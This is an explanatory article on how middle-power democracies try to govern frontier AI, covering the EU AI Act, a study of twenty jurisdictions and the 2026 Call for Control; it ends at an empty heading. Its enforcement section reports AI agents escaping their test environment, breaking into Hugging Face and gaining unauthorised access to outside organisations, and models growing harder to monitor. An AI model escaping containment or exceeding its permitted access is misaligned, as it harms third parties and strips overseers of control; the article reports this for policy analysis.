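# Middle-Power Democracies and the Governance of Transformative AI

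## What a middle-power democracy is, and where such states stand in AI

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a middle-power democracy is a democratic state, or a bloc of such states, outside the United States and China that can influence how the technology develops. Canada, France, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom are common examples. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, under whatever rules their governments set, while people in every country use those models and are affected by them. Middle-power democracies have to work out what influence they can have over a technology they mostly buy from abroad.

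Much of the writing on the subject concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect economies and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. This writing usually assumes that such AI is approaching. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has shaped much of the debate with his essays. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, which he published in January 2025, assumes that AI capabilities will rise rapidly over the next decade and that private companies in the United States and China, supported by their governments, will do most of the development.

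A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Compute means the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run a model. Lawmakers and researchers often use compute as a stand-in for capability because it is expensive and outsiders can estimate roughly how much went into a model, even when the developer doesn't disclose it.

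### Who counts as a middle power

The term "middle power" has no settled meaning in international relations. Scholars have defined it by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, in two main ways.

Leicht defines AI middle powers by economic advancement, so the term covers countries with a good deal to lose. He includes most advanced economies other than the United States and China, and names Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. In *The Awareness Gap*, he adds that these countries have no strong independent standing in AI, and he offers the G20 group of large economies, minus the United States and China, as a rough proxy. In *The Race Worth Winning*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, Leicht and Ball (2026) describe much the same group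 as nations with significant institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define AI middle powers by their position in the AI economy, not their wealth. An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are made, but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some control over how people deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They chose this definition because a test of economic advancement would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, where officials are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

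The two approaches overlap for eleven members and part ways on the rest.

| | Members |
|---|---|
| In Leicht's G20 proxy and in the sample of Schwab and colleagues | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Union |
| Only in Leicht's proxy | Argentina, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, African Union |
| Only in the sample of Schwab and colleagues | Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |

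Neither list is complete. Leicht's proxy leaves out Taiwan, Israel and Singapore, though he cites all three as having a valuable niche in AI, and it includes Indonesia, which few economists would call an advanced economy. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read. Their sample omits Norway and the Netherlands, though both would pass the test.

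Which approach is better depends on the question. Economic advancement is a sensible guide to which countries have industries that AI could enrich or ruin. Position identifies governments with a shared legal problem, since each must deal with models built elsewhere by companies beyond its legal reach. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a third criterion, ambition, and reserves the term for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence AI. Most of the countries these approaches identify fit a broad definition of a middle power as a state or bloc outside the United States and China with enough market, industry, expertise or diplomatic weight to influence AI.

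### Boundary cases

Schwab and colleagues' test depends on whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer. A jurisdiction does if a company headquartered there had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. They define a frontier model as California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 does, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

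France and Canada come closest to the threshold. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the European Union AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Both companies' models are estimated to have used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so both countries stay in the group. This classification is fragile because the threshold stays fixed as frontier models advance. If Mistral trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations next year, France would cease to be a middle power on this test, even if its gap with the best American models had grown. The French government would also have less control over a French frontier model than the model's nationality suggests. The American think tank Brookings notes in *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft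 for financing and customers.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent. If DeepMind counts as the developer, Britain hosts one of the world's leading laboratories. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom among their middle powers, which fits their rule only if the developer is Google in California. There are good reasons to treat Google as the developer. Parliament could pass a law binding DeepMind's London offices and staff, but the parent company decides where training runs take place and could move them. Published statistics also follow ownership. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists DeepMind's research under Google, which released twelve notable models in 2025, while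 its tally by country counts one for the United Kingdom. Britain does have a large pool of people who have built frontier systems, which other middle powers lack, and Leicht calls it first among equals in the group.

The European Union is a middle power in some respects and twenty-seven separate countries in others, so a claim that "Europe" could do something about AI is easier to believe when it concerns law than when it concerns money or hardware. The AI Act applies directly in France and Germany, and Schwab and colleagues therefore count the Union as a jurisdiction alongside those two members. Joint spending is harder because changes to the Union's long-term budget need unanimity, and according to Brookings its members still compete over where computing centres will go, whose company will lead and who will pay. Outsiders do not always treat the Union as a unit either. When the Biden administration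 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, in a rule that the Trump administration later rescinded, it placed EU members in different tiers.

### Middle powers that are not democracies

None of these definitions requires elections. Schwab and colleagues include the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, in their sample, and Leicht presents it as a model for other middle powers. It recognised that it had money to buy chips and energy to run them, and used both to negotiate a change in American export rules. Leicht's G20 proxy includes Russia and Saudi Arabia. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, prefers the label "technological swing states" for middle powers that combine technical capacity with the freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Her three cases are South Korea, India and Singapore, and one party has governed Singapore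 since independence.

Composite scores can also hide the difference. Schwab and colleagues rate the jurisdictions in their sample on six clusters of indicators, one of which combines democracy with AI-governance infrastructure. The Emirates score 5.08 out of 10 on that cluster, above Brazil at 4.84 and India at 4.64. The cluster may show that the sample spans a wide range, but it is not a ranking of democracies.

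The distinction matters because people give two different reasons for wanting middle powers to have a role in AI. Some want more of them to have a say so that two governments and a handful of companies do not hold all the power. An Emirati data centre serves that purpose about as well as a Canadian one. Others want democratic control of AI, meaning that voters, courts and a free press can check the people who run it. The Emirates add nothing to that, and their success in bargaining is weak evidence about what a government could achieve when it has to deal with a sceptical parliament and a planning system.

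The United States is a democracy, so an elected government already has jurisdiction over frontier AI in American hands. But Canadian and Japanese voters cannot vote in that government's elections. Appeals to democratic control by middle powers are therefore often claims about self-government, meaning whose electorate decides, and they need a separate argument from the one against authoritarian control.

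### The size of the gap

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, Stanford HAI reports, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion recorded for China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed investment. Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. In generative AI, which produces text, images and code, American investment far exceeded that of China and Europe combined, according to Stanford HAI's economy chapter.

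Capital spending by the largest technology companies is bigger still. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend a total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union's main response is to build AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running models. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of public money that it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together, that €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) is about a twentieth of what the five companies are expected to spend in 2026.

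Government budgets are a poor measure of investment in AI, even in the United States. Between 2013 and 2024, the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants, a fourteenth of what private investors supplied in 2025 alone. A middle power that matched US public spending would still spend far less than the AI companies.

Figures on computing capacity are less satisfactory. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), gives only a round, combined figure for the United States and China, around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, and that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A European gigafactory could hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. If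 each were only as powerful as an H100, that would be about 0.6% of the 2025 stock. Newer chips are several times faster, which would raise the gigafactory's share, but other buyers are also adding them to the world total.

Stanford HAI also gives counts by country of data centres and of notable AI models for 2025:

| | Notable AI models | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5,427 |
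| China | 30 | 449 |
| South Korea | 5 | not listed |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 523 |
| France | 1 | 322 |
| Canada | 1 | 337 |
| Germany | not listed | 529 |
| Japan | not listed | 222 |

The data-centre column counts sites regardless of size. Germany has more sites than China, but this does not mean it has more computing power. The model counts are more informative, but "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and includes models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are widely cited. South Korea's five notable models are evidence of a serious national industry, but they do not show that the country hosts frontier developers.

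The counts also change as Epoch AI adds older models to its database. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, later gave the 2025 totals as 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The order is the same, and the proportions are roughly the same. ECFR counted 73 leading models from the United States and China in 2024, and 13 from the rest of the world.

The middle powers look much stronger in the supply chain behind the models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three main producers of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the chips. Switzerland and Singapore have more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each hold only one part of the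 supply chain, and most middle-power democracies have nothing comparable.

### What these states stand to lose, and the main views

Leicht told Reed (2026), in an interview recorded in June 2026, that countries without their own frontier models face by default all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks is as dangerous in Oslo as in San Francisco, but Norway has no authority over how its developer trains or tests it. Protection may also depend on defensive tools that a foreign government can withhold, as American export controls showed when they led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If AI replaces work that a country used to sell abroad, the profits go to companies it can hardly tax, and the money for welfare payments shrinks just as more people need them. The country could lose military power too, since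 it may need near-frontier systems to deter an opponent that has them, and Leicht doubts that Washington would share its best systems even with close intelligence partners. These problems can call for opposite remedies, since a government worried mainly about risk may want AI development to slow down, while one worried about decline may want to adopt AI as fast as it can.

Analysts disagree on where a middle-power democracy should put its effort. Advocates of domestic regulation want it to write binding rules for any model sold or used in its market, as the EU has begun to do, although Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that requires developers to have their models evaluated. Advocates of diplomacy favour joint declarations, common standards and new international institutions, reasoning that states too small to influence a frontier developer alone might do so together.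 Another group wants middle powers to contribute through public AI security institutes that test advanced models and research their risks, work that the leaders do too little of. Leicht and Ball think middle powers should compete on how well they use foreign models in government and industry, and Chatham House advises countries to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to those models. ECFR wants the EU to lead a club that pools money and computing power to develop its own advanced AI, and Leicht, who in 2025 warned middle powers against a race they could not win, now also argues that they should build frontier models together. The most drastic proposal is a coalition of middle powers that would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

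## Domestic laws for models built abroad

A government that has no authority over a developer's staff or data centres can still set the terms for selling in its own market. A company in California must meet European conditions or give up its European revenue, even if American law stays the same. If a separate European model would cost more than compliance, the company will probably train one model that meets the European conditions and sell it everywhere. People in other countries would then benefit from the European law without having passed a similar one.

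Whether a foreign developer complies depends largely on whether it believes the threat of exclusion. A developer would be reluctant to leave the EU's market of twenty-seven countries, but it would lose little by leaving Chile or Norway. Smaller states can partly compensate by adopting the same requirements. Schwab and colleagues note that matching requirements in several sizeable economies change a developer's incentives wherever it is based. Even a large market gives a regulator little leverage if the regulator can't check compliance or gives way when the US government objects.

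### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed attempt to use market access in this way. It sorts general-purpose models largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The higher threshold, which the Commission is reviewing, is a tenth of the one in California's Senate Bill 53, so the EU's stricter duties cover some models that the Californian law leaves out.

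The EU's AI Act treats all providers the same regardless of nationality, except that a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a model on the market. The duties below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and from Arab 48's news report on the Act's enforcement, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

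| Provider of | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Write technical documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| A model with systemic risk, in addition | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack |

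Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to misuse a model or make it misbehave. A developer can avoid some of the documentation duties by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Most of the detail on how to meet these duties is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists the dangers a provider should examine, including major accidents, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories file reports on their models and a framework for managing these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

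The Code is the most detailed part of the European regime, but it binds only the companies that choose to sign it. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised European standards can create that presumption, and no such standards exist yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

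The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code adds a staged timetable for signatories. Neither requires providers to report most near misses. Under the Code, a provider must report one to the regulator only if it has reasonable grounds to think that the event seriously undermines its own case for the model's safety.

It is less clear whether outsiders must test a model. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts. Schwab and colleagues, however, conclude that the technical rules do not go as far as requiring third-party testing.

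The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Office can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of new models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, and those with models already on the market got extra time. The power to fine began in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

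### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Receiving either set does not mean that a company has broken the law.

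Two incidents had made the safety questions urgent. In the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

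In October the case became a dispute over the Act's scope. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed the report without verifying it and added that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

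This limit is serious because, if the official is right, a European regulator can act only after containment has failed and the damage has reached Europe. If the lawyers are right, it may not be able to act even then. Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which is hard to reconcile with her own official's account of testing.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act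 requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described opening investigations as a possible next step, so the "investigation" the press reported in October was probably not yet formal.

As far as public reports show, by late November the Commission had only asked questions, and had announced no fines and taken no models off the market. An open letter from The Future Society and other civil-society groups, which Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare, such as their compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties currently rely on providers' own statements.

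### Whether European rules spread

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the usual example of European rules becoming worldwide practice, which lawyers call the Brussels Effect. Companies rebuilt their data storage and consent systems to comply with it, and then had little reason to run weaker systems elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise a 2026 argument by Christoph that AI will mostly not follow this pattern, because the trained model can stay the same in every market while only the documents around it change. A provider can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. This costs little extra because the provider has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

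Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, European requirements will shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 paper by Iradukunda, who argues that all the safety measures in the Code of Practice already apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so on this view the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it.

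The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the Act contains both kinds of duty. A company that prepares a technical file for the AI Office has no obligation to show it to a regulator in Nairobi. The published summary of training content is also paperwork, but anyone in the world can read it. The security duty is the hardest to confine to Europe, because if a company protected only its European copies of a model, thieves could copy the same model from an American server.

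Governments can also prohibit AI systems from doing certain things. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Schwab and colleagues observe that developers' choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Removing the ability in training would remove it for every country. What the law accepts as compliance therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, because a developer that only filtered the outputs of European users would leave everyone else unprotected.

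So far there is little evidence either way on frontier models, because a company can answer the Commission's questions without changing its model. Evidence that a developer had retrained a model to satisfy the Code and then sold that version worldwide would support Iradukunda's view.

European law can also spread if other parliaments copy it, but this has happened little so far. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, some governments have borrowed the Act's category of high-risk AI systems, which is based on how a system is used, but none has adopted by name its classification of general-purpose models. Chile came close to importing the whole approach. A Chilean expert told them that the government's substitute bill followed the EU Act closely, and that universities, companies and civil society all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office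 in March 2026 has not pushed the bill forward. Switzerland has done little to copy the Act, and expert reviewers told the team that it relies on the Act already applying to foreign providers.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills of the twenty jurisdictions in this study for provisions on general-purpose AI. The search covered four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence, so that readers can distinguish, for example, a country without a reporting duty from one that nobody checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The dataset covers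 101 legal and policy instruments and contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the areas according to the study's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. The counts seem to differ because of Germany, whose own instruments cover two areas and which reaches four only through EU law. On either count, most of these governments have written something on most of the subjects, but only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

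The number of provisions a country has can overstate how much it regulates model providers. The United Kingdom has 44, more than anywhere outside the EU except Australia, and twelve of them are binding. All twelve come from two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit.

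According to the study's abstract, only the EU binds model developers to evaluation, but the body of the paper also identifies a South Korean law that does. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and two of those, Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI, apply to the company that built the model. Schwab and colleagues don't explain the inconsistency, and because the team lacked fluent Korean, they relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks to read the Korean law. Korea is best treated as a possible exception. The finding on incidents is firmer. No provider outside the EU is under a binding duty, already in force, to report serious AI incidents.

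South Korea has still gone further than any other country in the sample in writing its own binding rules for these models. Its Framework Act and implementing decree require AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. These duties apply only to models that reach a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, are close to the state of the art, and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but none of the corresponding Korean ones. Korea's AI law also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision the team found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, although a draft rule then out for consultation may fill part of the gap.

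Unlike Korea, Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. Its government relies on guidance, including a 2026 guideline that sets testing requirements for anyone selling generative AI to public bodies. This is legally much weaker than Korea's statute, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through bidding and procurement. A foreign developer that wants Japanese government contracts may therefore face firmer demands than the legal text suggests.

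The team acknowledges that it derived the study's definitions and four areas partly from the EU Act, so the EU was likely to score well on completeness. This bias does not explain why so few of the other provisions are binding.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that middle powers cannot use laws like these to constrain frontier development in the United States. He is criticizing the AI safety movement, the funders, researchers and policy groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He accepts that market rules legally apply only to sales, but thinks they amount to regulating development because developers can't feasibly build separate products for a large market. Christoph, by contrast, expects companies to split their compliance between markets. Leicht grants that the mechanism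 could work but doubts that Europe could sustain it.

Leicht's reason is that whenever a requirement becomes a real burden, a frontier developer can call on the US administration and its own economic weight to get round it. Foreign privacy regulation worked because officials built up the rules quietly, before politicians and the public were paying attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition arrived. Politicians and the public are already paying attention to AI, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies. Leicht expects no great change under a Democratic administration. He concedes that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to implement the Act, and that the Act's general troubles affect its rules for general-purpose models least. But he questions whether the transparency the chapter adds to California's existing requirements was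 worth the effort.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage, because it lets opponents in the United States dismiss safety proposals as European imports. In middle powers, he thinks, it makes governments lose patience with advocates who want them to use their scarce leverage over Washington for the good of the world. He wants the movement to focus instead on national interests by helping governments defend against criminal misuse of AI, avoid mass impoverishment if revenue moves to American laboratories, and draw up serious AI strategies. He would accept less government interest in safety regulation in return.

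Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these jurisdictions have already made the shift Leicht recommends, because their rules mainly concern how people buy, deploy and use AI. The finding is sound, but it answers only part of his argument. A central bank's guidance on chatbots, for example, governs deployment but does little to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks or replace lost tax revenue. The study left out defence and industrial policy, so it can't show whether governments are pursuing Leicht's larger programme.

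Schwab and colleagues' count does not show why binding rules are so rare. Either fear of American retaliation or domestic politics would produce the pattern they found. A Canadian expert told them that Canada is reluctant to pass a general AI law because it wants to help companies commercialise the technology, and Chile's bill met opposition at home. The count also does not show whether the existing rules change any developer's behaviour, because the researchers coded what documents require and say they did not observe whether companies file reports or whether authorities act on them.

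Events since August provide better evidence on that point, though the evidence is mixed. Leicht wrote before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission has since asked American companies about their security practices and received answers, which is more than sceptics of the Act might have expected. But his prediction concerns rules that hurt companies, and answering a questionnaire is a very small burden for a large one. A real test would be an order to withdraw a leading American model, or a fine in the hundreds of millions of euros, followed by objections from the US government.

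The same events also weaken Leicht's view that frontier regulation is something a middle power does for the world at its own expense. The November open letter argues that AI agents attacked European IT systems this year and that enforcement would benefit European companies. If it is right about the attacks, a European government that demands better containment from OpenAI or Anthropic is protecting its own hospitals and businesses, which is the kind of national interest Leicht wants safety advocates to serve.

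## Joint declarations and proposed international institutions

A national law sets conditions for only one market, and few markets outside the EU are large enough that a frontier developer would mind losing them. Middle powers have therefore also tried to act together. Groups of governments published two joint texts on frontier models in 2026, the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call in November. Britain wants to go further and broker a global agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

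### What states can do together

A group of middle powers can bring rivals together. American and Chinese officials may not want to negotiate at each other's invitation, but both governments signed the declaration that Britain prepared for the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. A group can also agree on common tests, so that developers follow one procedure instead of a separate one for each country.

Incident reports are more useful when governments share them. If an AI agent probes a hospital in Oslo and a bank in Toronto in the same week, neither government can see the pattern without the other's report. Governments can also prepare an institution before the great powers want one. They can agree on definitions, test inspection methods and draft a founding document, so that the United States and China have something to join if they change their minds.

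None of this obliges frontier developers to do anything, and neither did earlier efforts. Through the Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define for themselves which risks would be intolerable.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Støre said they were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had raised, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

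The official English text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, they ask UN members to explore creating an international institution.

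The Call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can only make testing compulsory for its own staff. Only a government can require the company to test, and none of the signatories promised to legislate. The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures. They do want such measures, but they did not agree to any. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is more exact in stating that the Call has no binding force and creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime.

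The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow AI development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development in the preceding weeks, so on this point the governments asked for less than some of the companies they were addressing.

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish announcement of the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, and the official list of 21 September bears this out:

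| | Signatories of the Call for Control, 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

The numbers match because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, which may reflect a late signature or a miscount. France is not on the official list, though other leaders could still sign the statement.

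The United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign either. No signatory country therefore hosts a frontier developer, and the Netherlands is the only participant that holds a critical part of the chip supply chain. The Commission is the only signatory that can already demand documents from frontier developers and fine them. The group also includes non-democracies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers, but counts Singapore and the Emirates as non-democracies, and Bahrain and Kazakhstan are not democracies either. This breadth helps if the aim is a UN institution, which would need votes from every kind of government, but it would be a weakness if the aim were to put AI under democratic control.

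### The proposed UN institution

The signatories want the institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning defined levels of dangerous ability. They left the thresholds for later negotiation.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply than the compute thresholds in European and Korean law, because someone has to test whether the model can, for example, break into a power company without human help. The institution could therefore do its work only if developers gave evaluators the access the signatories ask for.

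Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. The Call's signatories similarly want oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This aim may have made the Call more attractive to Kenya and South Africa.

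The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on verification. Inspectors can measure uranium and seal it in a store, whereas anyone who holds a model's trained parameters can copy them. Most of the sites an AI inspectorate would need to visit are in the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its founding in 1957, but neither the United States nor China signed the Call. President Donald Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and on the eve of the launch American and Chinese officials were discussing a separate channel for AI concerns, The Jakarta Post reported.

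The UN's leadership is more receptive. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also welcomed the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel. A new body could build on existing mechanisms such as the panel, which supplies evidence about AI's risks and opportunities, but UN members would still have to decide who sets standards and who checks compliance.

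Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks this is the wrong use of governments' time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer hacking, and to make developers liable. He expects the reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

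Spielkamp is right about the delay, and the Commission's slow start on enforcement supports his complaint that governments are not using their existing powers. But only the EU and the United States can use his remedy. Norway and Kenya can't fine OpenAI billions of euros, and a joint body may be their only way to have a say in how companies test frontier models. The Commission can also enforce the AI Act while its president supports a new institution, as long as diplomacy doesn't become an excuse for not enforcing the law.

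### The Paris Call

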